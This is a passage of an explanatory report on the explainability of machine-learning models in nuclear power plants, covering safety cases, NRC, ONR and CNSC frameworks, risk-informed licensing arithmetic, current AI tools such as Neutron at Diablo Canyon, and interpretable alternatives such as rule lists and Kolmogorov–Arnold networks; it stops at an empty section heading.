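# Explainability of machine-learning models in nuclear reactor operation, and what it does for regulator trust

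## Why opaque models are hard to accept in a nuclear plant

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and usable account of why a model produced an output. It becomes an issue in nuclear power when a company wants to use a machine-learning model where it could affect reactor safety, because the company must show a public regulator that the system will behave as claimed. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Many are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot follow how an input leads to an output, even if every number inside the model is available. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a literature review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) single out this property as an obstacle to accepting machine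 learning in nuclear safety.

### Who runs a reactor, and what keeps it safe

A power reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, and the heat makes steam for a turbine. The licensee, called the dutyholder in British documents, is the organisation legally responsible for the plant. Its operators work at the controls. A regulator grants the licence, inspects the plant and decides whether the licensee's evidence is good enough. At Diablo Canyon in California, the licensee is Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and the regulator is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC renewed the plant's federal licence after a three-year process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026).

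The NRC and its counterparts in Britain and Canada, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). However, one agency's acceptance of a system does not bind the others.

A reactor's protection system automatically shuts it down when conditions become unsafe, typically by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core. This is called a reactor trip. Instruments measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux, and the system acts when a reading passes a fixed limit. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure the same quantity and the reactor trips if any two of them pass the limit, a rule simple enough to state in one sentence.

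Engineers build several independent layers of safety into a nuclear plant so that it never depends on just one, an approach called defence in depth. In addition to the protection system, ordinary control systems keep the plant away from its limits, emergency cooling removes heat after a trip, and a containment building holds in radioactive material if the fuel fails. Designers also duplicate equipment within a layer, build the duplicates on different principles and keep them physically apart, so that one fire or one design error does not disable them all. The three regulators expect these principles to still apply where a plant uses artificial intelligence (AI).

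The licensee sets out its reasoning in a safety case, which documents the claims, arguments and evidence that a plant or system is acceptably safe. For example, the licensee might claim that the protection system will trip the reactor if coolant pressure falls too low. The evidence would include design documents, failure analyses and test records, and the argument would explain why they support the claim. In the UK, the licensee must also meet a legal standard by showing that it has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The burden of proof lies with the licensee throughout, so a regulator who cannot tell how a system will behave can withhold approval without proving it dangerous.

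### How training produces a model

Machine learning is a branch of AI, and deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a very simple example at the other end of the scale: a model that predicts a plant's thermal losses from the temperature of its cooling water. In its plainest form the model is a straight line:

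loss = a + b × temperature

The training data are past records of both quantities. A training algorithm finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded losses. An engineer can interpret the result because b is the extra loss for each degree of warming, and thermodynamics gives a fair idea of what b should be.

A neural network does the same kind of job with many more numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the recorded answer and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times over the whole data set. A large network can hold millions of weights, and usually no single weight corresponds to a quantity an engineer would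 recognise. The IAEA notes that this level of complexity obscures a model's internal logic, so engineers have to validate it by its performance and other indirect methods.

Training of this kind, with a recorded answer for every input, is supervised learning. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without recorded answers, for example to pick out unusual sensor readings, and reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn the highest score on a goal its designers set. In each case developers should keep back independent test data to measure performance on cases not used in training. Some models keep learning in service. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study the British safety consultancy wrote for ONR, mostly leaves these aside, because the licensee would have to show that every possible later change in behaviour is safe.

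Discussions of such models often conflate transparency, interpretability, explainability and post-hoc explanation. Transparency here means that people can inspect a model's code, weights and training data. Interpretability means that a person can read and check the model's own structure, as with the straight line above. A neural network whose developer hands over every weight is transparent but still not interpretable. Explainability is broader than interpretability, because a usable account of an output can come from either a readable structure or a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Usage varies, and the IAEA applies the word "explainable" to decision trees and linear regression, which the stricter vocabulary calls interpretable.

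Reliability is distinct from explainability. It is the probability that a system performs its function when required, under stated conditions. The straight-line model is easy to read but will be wrong on every hot day if the true relationship is a curve, whereas a black box might be right almost every time. Adelard reproduces a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of nine characteristics of trustworthy AI, in which explainability and reliability are separate items. A licensee that can explain its model well therefore still has to show that the model works, and the three regulators add that no method exists to put a failure probability on an AI component.

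### How engineers justify conventional safety software

Conventional safety software gains acceptance because each requirement can be traced through the design and code to a test. The rule above, for example, requires the reactor to trip if at least two of four channels show pressure below a stated limit. Designers specify a comparison for each channel and a voting step, and programmers write the code for both. Testers then feed in readings just above, at and just below the limit, in every combination of channels, and record whether the trip signal appears.

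An assessor can trace this chain in either direction. She can start from a requirement and find the corresponding design element, lines of code and test, or start from a line of code and find the requirement behind it. Code with no requirement behind it is suspect. Adelard lists the assumptions this relies on: there is a complete specification of what the system should do for any input; people can see how design choices affect behaviour; enough analysis and testing will find the faults; and engineers can then remove those faults or guard against them.

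British practice organises the evidence into two legs. The first, production excellence, shows that the developers followed recognised standards and good practice at every stage from specification to finished system. The second, independent confidence-building measures, has people outside the development team examine and test the product. The two complement each other because a sound process can still let a fault through, and testing can miss a fault that a sound process would have prevented.

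CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that, unlike black-box AI, most existing nuclear systems have logic circuits that control-room operators can memorise, so they can readily see when one is malfunctioning. Operators learn to trust their meters and alarms because these are reliable and predictable, and because a doubtful reading is easy to check against another channel or instrument. The instruments don't need to provide explanations, because operators already know how the circuits should respond and can compare the panel with what they expect.

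### Where a trained model breaks the chain

The first difficulty is that the written requirement does not fully specify what the model should do. A developer might ask for a model that finds cracks in ultrasonic inspection data, but that goal does not settle what the output should be for each signal the probe could return. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the expected behaviour for all inputs, they could probably write a conventional program to produce it. They use machine learning for tasks where they cannot state that behaviour. The training data then act as the real specification, which may differ from the written one in ways nobody intended. If the examples contain few cracks of a certain shape, the model in effect has a weaker, undocumented requirement for that shape.

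A reviewer can point to the line in the protection software that compares pressure with the limit, but a trained network may have no identifiable group of weights that corresponds to "report a crack longer than three millimetres". The network's designers chose the data, the architecture and the training method, but they did not write the behaviour, so an assessor has no intermediate design to check against the requirement.

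Faults are also harder to correct in a neural network than in conventional software. A programmer who finds a wrong limit changes one number, retests the affected function and runs regression tests on the rest. If a network misses a type of crack, its developer adds examples and retrains it, which can change its response to every other input, including those it used to handle correctly. Adelard concludes that each such change calls for repeating all the testing and usually the whole training process. It also concludes that eliminating all errors from an AI component is effectively impossible.

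Nobody tests conventional software exhaustively either, but testers can read its code to work out which tests are enough. If the code makes one comparison, a tester can check a few values around the limit and infer the rest, because the program treats all the values on one side alike. Testers can't make that inference about a neural network. Its output can differ sharply between two nearly identical inputs, so correct results on two inputs are little evidence about the inputs between them. Testing every input is also impossible. Even a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of those images would be meaningless noise, but nobody has a reliable way to list the ones that a plant might produce.

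This weakens both legs of the British approach. Production excellence needs settled good practice to measure a developer against, and good practice in AI development is still changing quickly. For the trained model, the independent leg is reduced largely to testing from the outside. Some older techniques still apply. For example, static analysis, which examines code without running it, can prove that the software executing the model contains no run-time errors, but it can't show that the weights encode the right behaviour.

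Adelard considers these difficulties effectively insurmountable with present technology for all but the simplest applications, at least if the aim is to match the reliability of conventional software. It does not rule out AI, however. Under the ALARP standard, a licensee may be able to show that a model removes more risk than it adds, provided the remaining risk is tolerable. An explanation could support that argument by showing which inputs the model relies on, including any whose influence makes no physical sense. It could not supply the missing specification, and an assessor probably could not use explanations of individual outputs to predict how the model will handle an untested input.

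### Who needs the explanation

People need different things from an explanation depending on their role. An operator needs one to decide what to do now. If a diagnostic model reports that a feedwater pump is failing, the operator wants to know which readings led to that diagnosis, so that she can check them on other instruments and either act on the advice or disregard it. Adelard argues that operators must be able to scrutinise and challenge an AI system's output, and that the interface should let them query its reasoning and data. It also warns that human supervision works only if the person recognises when to step in and has time to bring the plant to a safe state. An explanation for operators therefore has to be quick to read and expressed in terms of the plant, and it should not encourage them to accept everything the model reports.

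The licensee's engineer has more time and must answer a broader question, whether the model is fit for its purpose and what to change if it is not. One of the IAEA's examples is a model that predicts moisture carryover in boiling-water reactors. Moisture carryover is water that travels with the steam towards the turbine, where it can damage components and increase staff's exposure to radiation. The model's developers stressed that they needed expert knowledge of the physics and that nuclear data sets tend to be small. A small data set leaves few test cases, so it helps the engineer to see whether the prediction depends on quantities that plausibly govern moisture. If it depends on a signal with no physical connection to the steam, she has reason to doubt the model even if its test scores are good.

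The regulator's staff judge an argument that somebody else has made. They treat an explanation of the model as evidence for a claim, so they also have to examine the method that produced it. The IAEA advises anyone who uses an explanation technique in a safety claim to understand how it works and what its results imply about the system's performance. A coloured chart that helps an operator find the right gauge may be almost worthless to the regulator as evidence unless the licensee can also show that the chart reflects what the model actually computes. According to Adelard, trust between organisations depends on documented and demonstrated properties of the system, which in the nuclear sector means a safety justification backed by evidence.

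### What plants use in 2026

Nuclear engineers have tried machine learning since the 1990s, but regular use in plants is recent and consists largely of work on documents, maintenance records and planning. The best-known case is Neutron, a search tool made by the start-up Atomic Canyon and used at Diablo Canyon. According to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation’s first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*, the company trained sentence-embedding algorithms on 53 million pages of public NRC documents. These algorithms turn each sentence into a set of numbers that captures its meaning, so a search can find passages close in meaning to a question even when they share none of its words.

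PG&E introduced the tool in stages. In The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), one of its vice presidents called the tool a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". The plant has used it regularly since August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026). At the safety committee's February 2026 meeting, its consultant, Richard McWhorter, reported that staff still make the decisions and check that the tool's findings are correct. He saw no significant safety concern in PG&E's plans but advised the committee to review them frequently.

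In August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026) announced the release across the US fleet of a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), developed with three industry bodies. The company explains in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* that NIVA answers questions from industry-wide records and searches reports of operating experience, while Neutron works inside a plant on that station's own procedures and maintenance history. According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered the chance to integrate AI into their operations this year, and most have accepted. "Operations" overstates NIVA's role, since it currently only helps with finding and summarising text.

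Such tools also largely avoid the problem of opacity. NIVA's answers cite the source records, so an engineer can check a statement against them without understanding the model. The citations do not show why the model selected those records or what it missed.

Other uses are closer to the reactor. The IAEA reports that several plants use AI to sort condition reports, in which staff record defects, by how serious each defect is and how the plant should deal with it. The moisture-carryover model already informs core reload planning. But most proposed applications were still in pilot phases when the agency published its report in September 2025. Some tools that flag possible flaws in ultrasonic inspection data had reached field trials. Researchers had tested, on a full-scope simulator, a system that helps operators detect faults. The results were encouraging for the crews, but the system was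 not yet in service in a working control room.

Machine learning is rarely used to support a safety function. In 2024 the three regulators described experience with AI in nuclear safety and security applications as limited, with much of the activity still in research. None of the applications in the IAEA's survey is a trained model that trips a reactor. Opacity is probably only part of the reason. Engineering standards also call for the simplest technology that will do the job, and a neural network isn't needed to compare a pressure reading with a limit.

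The boundary may still shift. When PG&E announced Neutron, executives told Utility Dive that it could eventually play a more direct role in plant construction and operations. Some lawmakers and AI experts have called for more guardrails with that possibility in mind. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting function for NIVA later in 2026 that would use vetted information to guide staff through technical questions.

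## Deciding how much explanation a function needs

How much a licensee has to explain about a model depends mainly on what it uses the model for. For example, a model can learn what a pump's sensor readings look like in normal operation and alert staff when they change. The NRC has studied this use for the periodic tests that plants run on important equipment. If the plant keeps its regular pump tests and adds the alerts, the next test should still catch a fault that the model misses. If the alerts replace the tests, a missed fault could leave an emergency pump broken until the plant needs it. The licensee therefore needs much stronger evidence to replace the tests than to supplement them, even though the algorithm is the same.

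The applicable rules also depend on what the AI is used for. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that different regulations might apply when a plant uses AI to train staff than when it uses AI to choose maintenance intervals. It adds that using AI to set technical specifications, the operating limits in a plant's licence, brings further requirements. Regulators apply more scrutiny to uses with greater consequences, which they call a graded approach.

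### Consequence and autonomy

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI into four regions of a chart. The vertical axis shows how much a failure would matter to safety or security, and the horizontal axis shows how much the AI system does without a person. In the table below, the examples for regions 3 and 4 follow the kinds of use the regulators mention, and those for the other two regions are illustrations.

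| Region | Effect of an AI failure on safety | Who decides | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | A person, with help from the AI | Searching plant documents, as Neutron does at Diablo Canyon |
| 2 | Minimal or none | The AI, with little or no human involvement | Adjusting cooling-tower fans to get more electricity from the turbine |
| 3 | Could be significant | A person, with help from the AI | Recommending maintenance on an emergency cooling pump |
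| 4 | Could be significant | The AI, with little or no human involvement | Controlling reactor power or deciding when to trip the reactor |

An explanation probably helps most with uses like the emergency pump. An engineer has time to check the readings behind the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and an unnoticed error could leave the pump unable to run. The regulators expect a robust verification process for such uses, and an explanation can be part of it.

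When a model controls reactor power, a person might be able to verify its output in principle, but there may be no time to read an explanation and prevent harm. The regulators conclude that either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm when it doesn't. Explanations can still help engineers examine the model before it enters service and help investigators after an incident.

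The regulators also warn about common-cause failure, in which one error disables several things at once. If several reactors use the same model to plan maintenance on safety equipment, a single flaw could affect all of them. Engineers checking the recommendations at each plant provide less protection if they all rely on the same misleading explanation.

Placing a use on the chart takes judgement, and the regulators do not claim that the chart can quantify risk. They suggest considering whether the tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether staff can verify its output by other means. A document search looks harmless by these standards if an engineer uses it to find a manual, but less so if she uses it to find every past failure of a safety valve and has no other way to notice if the search misses one.

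The horizontal axis draws on an earlier scheme in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, also known as NUREG-2261, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027. It has five levels:

- Level 0: the plant does not use AI.
- Level 1, insight: AI helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect safety or control.
- Level 2, collaboration: AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
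- Level 3, operation: AI makes such decisions and acts on them under human supervision.
- Level 4, fully autonomous: AI operates, controls and adapts the system without relying on people.

The NRC expects that higher levels of autonomy may need greater scrutiny, and it distinguishes autonomy from automation. A conventional protection system trips the reactor without human help, but the NRC counts it as automation because it follows a rule that engineers wrote. In an autonomous system, training determines when the system acts and what it does.

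These levels combine autonomy and the consequences of failure in a single scale. Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect safety, and every higher level covers uses that could. The cooling-tower controller therefore has no obvious place, since it acts alone but would do little harm if it failed. The regulators' 2024 chart avoids this by treating autonomy and consequences separately.

Neither scheme sets a standard for how good an explanation has to be. NUREG-2261 lists explainability among 15 technical topics for the NRC to study but doesn't say how much is required at any autonomy level. The agency's newer plan, Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, covers how NRC staff use AI and has no autonomy levels for plants.

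### Safety classes

Engineers must also assign each function to a formal safety class, which determines the standards for designing, testing and maintaining the equipment that performs it. Many countries use IEC 61226, an international standard for instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, which defines three categories. Category A functions, such as tripping the reactor, play the principal role in preventing an event from becoming a serious accident. Category B functions complement them, for instance by keeping the plant safe once the first automatic actions have stabilised it. Category C functions, such as detecting a fire, have a supporting or indirect role. Functions with no role in safety fall outside the categories.

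The main American distinction is between safety-related and non-safety-related equipment. Equipment is safety-related if it is relied on, during and after the accidents the plant must withstand, to keep the reactor's coolant system intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to limit the release of radiation off site. Everything else is non-safety-related, which normally includes the turbine, even though a turbine fault can trip the reactor.

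A licensee can refine this under section 50.69 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), which adds the equipment's importance to overall risk. This produces four classes:

- RISC-1: safety-related and important to risk
- RISC-2: non-safety-related but important to risk
- RISC-3: safety-related but of low importance to risk
- RISC-4: non-safety-related and of low importance to risk

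The NRC's research office has tried using these classes to grade tools that monitor equipment condition. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists four factors: the RISC class of the equipment; whether the tool describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one; what happens if the tool is wrong; and whether the technology is proven or novel. A novel model that predicts failures in a RISC-1 pump would therefore get close scrutiny, while a proven vibration display on a RISC-4 fan would get little.

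Iyengar's office is also developing a possible framework for evaluating machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes. The framework covers levels of autonomy, reliability and explainability. It may be the closest the NRC has come to linking explainability with the grading of a function, but the work was still under way in May 2026.

A higher class raises the standard for the whole body of evidence, and a better explanation cannot meet that standard alone.

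### When a licensee has to ask first

American licensees make many changes to their plants without asking the NRC, as 10 CFR 50.59 allows. The rule covers changes to anything in the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. The licensee needs a licence amendment first if the change alters the technical specifications or meets any one of eight criteria.

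Four of the criteria concern more than minimal increases in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two concern the possibility of a different type of accident from those in the report, or of a malfunction with a different result. The last two concern the design limits that protect barriers such as the fuel cladding, and departures from the report's methods of analysis.

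Opacity causes the most trouble when a model introduces new ways to fail. Suppose a licensee wants to replace a conventional pump controller with a neural network. Engineers can list how the old controller might fail: the pump could stick on, stick off or respond slowly. The network might also vary the pump's speed in a pattern nobody had considered. A chart showing that the network usually relies on flow and pressure would not rule this out. A separate device that limits the pump's speed might be more useful, because engineers could then analyse the effects of every speed the device allows, and of rapid changes between those speeds, without predicting what the network will do.

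The allowance for "minimal" increases is fairly small. Under NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, a calculated increase in accident frequency generally counts as minimal if it is no more than 10 percent. Licensees without a calculation can use engineering judgement, but this is harder to defend if nobody can say what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions. Retraining a model can raise the 50.59 question again. In Britain, where the law sets goals more than detailed rules, licensees grade modifications by safety significance under their own arrangements, which ONR oversees.

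### How much added risk the NRC accepts

Section 50.59 determines whether a licensee needs the NRC's permission, but not whether the NRC will grant it. To support a request, the licensee can use a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from the failure probabilities of components and people. The NRC explains how it weighs the results in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. The guide divides increases in this frequency into three bands:

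- Below 10⁻⁶ per year, or one in a million, the increase is very small and the NRC will generally consider the change.
- Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year, the increase is small and the NRC will consider the change if the plant's total core damage frequency is reasonably below 10⁻⁴ per year.
- Above 10⁻⁵ per year, the NRC would not normally consider the change.

The limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower. The licensee also has to comply with existing regulations, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC therefore calls its approach risk-informed, whereas a strictly risk-based approach would decide on the calculated number alone.

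No method exists to find an AI component's failure probability, but a licensee can sometimes do without it and instead estimate how the model's decisions would affect the plant.

### The turbine-maintenance example

The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine and identifies maintenance the plant could reduce. This use could affect safety, although it looks low-consequence because the turbine isn't a safety system. Less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, some of which would trip the reactor, and each reactor trip places a demand on the safety systems.

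CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give no figures, but some assumed ones show how the calculation works. Suppose turbine faults trip the reactor 0.5 times a year, or once every two years, and the probability of core damage after each trip is 10⁻⁶. If reduced maintenance raises the trip rate to 0.8 a year, the added core damage frequency is:

(0.8 − 0.5) × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year

This is in the very small band. If the trip rate rises to 5 a year, the addition is:

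(5 − 0.5) × 10⁻⁶ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The increase is now large enough that the NRC would also want to know the plant's total core damage frequency. The boundary between the two bands is 1.5 trips a year, because one extra trip a year adds exactly 10⁻⁶ to that frequency.

The arithmetic is easy once the licensee knows the new trip rate, but an opaque model makes that rate hard to estimate. Suppose the maintenance tool used a readable rule, such as "skip the next valve inspection if the last four found no wear". An engineer could work out which inspections the plant would skip, look up the faults those inspections had found and estimate how many extra trips would follow. With a black box, she can see this month's recommendations but can't tell what the model will recommend next year, when the data have changed, so she has little basis for choosing between estimates of 0.8 and 5.

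A post-hoc explanation would help only a little. It might show that the model relies on vibration records and past repairs, which would be reassuring but wouldn't provide a trip rate. It would be more useful if it exposed a mistake, for example that the model recommends skipping inspections of a part because staff rarely recorded its faults.

The licensee has other ways to limit the trip rate. An engineer could approve each reduction, so that the plant never acts on a recommendation she can't justify from the maintenance records. The licensee could also cap the number of tasks it drops each year and calculate the trip rate as if every dropped task were a mistake. If the result stayed below 1.5 trips a year, it would matter much less that nobody understood the model.

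Waiting to see how often the reactor trips is a weak test. If trips happen independently at a true rate of 1.5 a year, about 22 percent of years will have none. Worn parts may also take several years to fail, so early results could look better than later ones.

The probability of core damage after each trip could also change. If the plant also cut maintenance on the pumps that supply the steam generators with water, the reactor might be harder to cool after a trip. If the probability of core damage per trip rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ while trips rose from 0.5 to 0.8 a year, the core damage frequency would rise by 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. This is 25 times the original estimate, which counted only the extra trips.

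The example also shows how the NRC's two tests can give different results. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 trips a year is an increase of 60 percent, far above the 10 percent threshold in the guidance on section 50.59. If that section applied, the licensee would probably have to ask the NRC first, even though the added risk would count as very small under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

But section 50.59 might not apply, because safety analysis reports often leave out routine maintenance schedules. The licensee would still have to monitor the turbine under the Maintenance Rule, which covers equipment whose failure could trip the reactor. Iyengar notes that this rule concerns how effective maintenance is. The NRC's first sign of a problem might therefore be the extra trips.

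### Which rules may change

The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under Executive Order 14300. On 1 July 2026, it proposed a package of reactor-licensing reforms that it described as more flexible, risk-informed and performance-based (NRC, 2026). According to Power Magazine, the 553-page proposal combines 17 measures and would affect quality assurance and how licensees modify their plants.

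The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend 10 CFR Part 50 and other parts. Part 50 contains the definition of safety-related equipment, the RISC classes and section 50.59, which governs plant modifications. A licensee planning to introduce a model in 2027 should check the final wording, especially in section 50.59. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. The existing text applies until a final rule takes effect.

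A second proposal, on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight, would also amend Part 50, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed it for publication on 14 September 2026, with a final rule in March 2027. The NRC also expected to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, a design standard for safety systems, on 30 October 2026. Adopting it could affect how engineers design a safety-related system that contains a model, but would not determine which systems are safety-related.

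Regulatory Guide 1.174 is guidance, so the NRC can revise its thresholds without a rulemaking. IEC 61226 is an international standard and doesn't depend on American rules. Part 53, which the NRC published as a final rule in March 2026, is an alternative licensing route for future reactors and does not replace the rules for plants with existing licences.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

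Since autumn 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, on its web pages. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September and says the new term refers to the same technologies. On an NRC page, the term can therefore mean an ordinary model that monitors a pump, although elsewhere superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people.

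The NRC considers its current framework generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance might help in some specific areas. It bases this view on an October 2024 gap analysis by the Southwest Research Institute, which covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The guides describe methods the NRC accepts for meeting its regulations. For each guide, the institute considered whether a licensee could use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it gave reviewers enough help in evaluating that use.

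The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the largest was periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides assume that people do the work. The other categories were:

- other manual actions
- special computations
- testing before and during start-up
- control-room habitability
- safety-related software
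- radiation safety
- training and human factors

The regulations themselves posed fewer problems, because most require a result without specifying who must achieve it or how. But the rules for calculating emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, a material's resistance to cracking, call for physics-based models with particular attributes. A model that had only learned patterns from data would probably not qualify, however accurate it was. These rules come close to requiring interpretability directly, but only for these calculations.

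Rules flexible enough to allow AI can still leave a licensee unsure how to get it approved. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the NRC, acknowledged this in early 2025, describing the regulations as "fairly flexible enough" but verifying explainability and interpretability as "a little more nuanced" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*).

Seven months later, Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. His working group had considered nine options. Its least preferred options included changing nothing, writing new regulations, and relying on industry standards, which the gap analysis had found do not readily address the gaps. The group preferred forms of guidance such as technical reports, interim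 guidance for NRC staff, or one regulatory guide for all uses of AI.

Some critics want rules specific to AI. In the Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, Steve Saunders accuses the NRC of claiming that its existing rules are sufficient while admitting that none were written for AI. He reports that four US reactors already use AI in live operation. He also quotes an unnamed former head of the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory, who thought it dangerous for an industry analyst to dismiss the concern.

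The number of reactors is weak evidence of danger, because the four reactors use AI in very different ways. One is a small research reactor at Purdue University. Another belongs to PG&E, whose best-known AI tool searches documents. The two owned by Constellation Energy are more relevant. Saunders reports that the company uses AI for predictive maintenance, fuel-cycle optimisation and monitoring core temperatures. Errors in some of these tasks could affect safety, but he doesn't say whether staff check the outputs before acting on them, which would make a large difference to the risk.

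Saunders also claims that other nuclear countries have updated their regulations for AI. This is doubtful for Britain and Canada, judging by their regulators' 2024 paper with the NRC, which states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

His main complaint is stronger, and the NRC's own working group partly supports it. A licensee can classify a function and estimate the added risk, but the NRC has not settled how well the licensee must be able to explain the model. The NRC could settle this through guidance, without a new regulation.

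In *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) describe a mock licensing review that offers one possible starting point. One national laboratory prepared an application for a fault-diagnosis model, and another developed a way to evaluate it. They propose rating an AI system's transparency on four levels. At the first, the system is a black box; at the next three, it gives users a coarse, useful or accurate mental model of how it works. They suggest using the ratings as a checklist for whether an application is ready for review, but don't specify which level each kind of function needs.

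Vilim and colleagues leave for future work the related problem of deriving the accuracy an AI system needs from its effect on plant safety. Regulators could set transparency requirements in the same way, by first working out what harm could result if someone misunderstood the model's output. The project's report was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

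## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

Once a licensee has decided what a model is for, its developers can either build an interpretable model or train a black box and rely on post-hoc explanations of its outputs.

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey has a maintenance problem that developers could approach with either a readable model or an opaque one that they then explain. Steam leaving the turbine condenses on tubes cooled by water from the Delaware River. Pumps push the water through chambers called waterboxes, where grass and debris collect, block the tubes and reduce the flow. The cooling system isn't safety-related, but this waterbox fouling reduces the plant's electricity output. When staff cleaned one waterbox in August 2018, the unit's output rose by 30 to 40 megawatts, according to *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*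 (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022).

Fouling reduces the flow of water, so each litre carries away more heat and the gap between the inlet and outlet temperatures grows. The inlet pressure also rises, and the pump motor usually draws more current, but sometimes less. An engineer could write these symptoms as rules, or train a neural network on years of readings. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), working with Salem's owner, Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG), have tried models ranging from a single decision tree to a neural network.

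### Rules, trees and equations

A rule list is one of the simplest interpretable models. For fouling, it might read:

- If the temperature difference is above 16 °F and the motor current is above 240 amps, report fouling.
- Otherwise, if the temperature difference is above 18 °F, report fouling.
- Otherwise, report a healthy waterbox.

These limits are invented, but an algorithm can learn similar ones from data. An engineer can follow any set of readings through the list and object to a limit that makes no physical sense. A decision tree arranges similar tests in branches, so each answer determines the next test.

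A learned list is only readable if it is short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the aim as finding the model that minimizes:

fraction of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size can be the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough.

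The CORELS algorithm took under a minute to find the best list of if-then rules for predicting re-arrest in a set of Florida criminal records. The list had three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so an engineer can plot the effect of temperature separately from that of motor current. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. A formula allows some checks that a rule list doesn't, such as whether the units balance and whether the result stays sensible as the flow approaches zero.

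Another way to get a formula is to train a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). An ordinary neural network learns a weight for each connection, while a KAN learns a curve. Developers can then replace the curves with standard functions and write out the network as an equation. Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025), in *Opening the Black-Box*, compared KANs with ordinary neural networks on eight nuclear data sets and found similar accuracy when the models had a limited number of outputs.

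A KAN can have far fewer parameters than a deep neural network and still be too large to read. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction* (2026) used KANs to predict how radiation makes reactor vessel steel brittle. One tuned KAN matched a deep neural network's accuracy with 93 times fewer parameters. But the deep networks had about a million parameters each, so a 93-fold reduction still leaves more than 10,000, far too many for an engineer to check by eye. A much simpler KAN in the same paper came close to the accuracy of the industry's standard model, and that result is probably more useful to a licensee.

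### Inferring faults from physics

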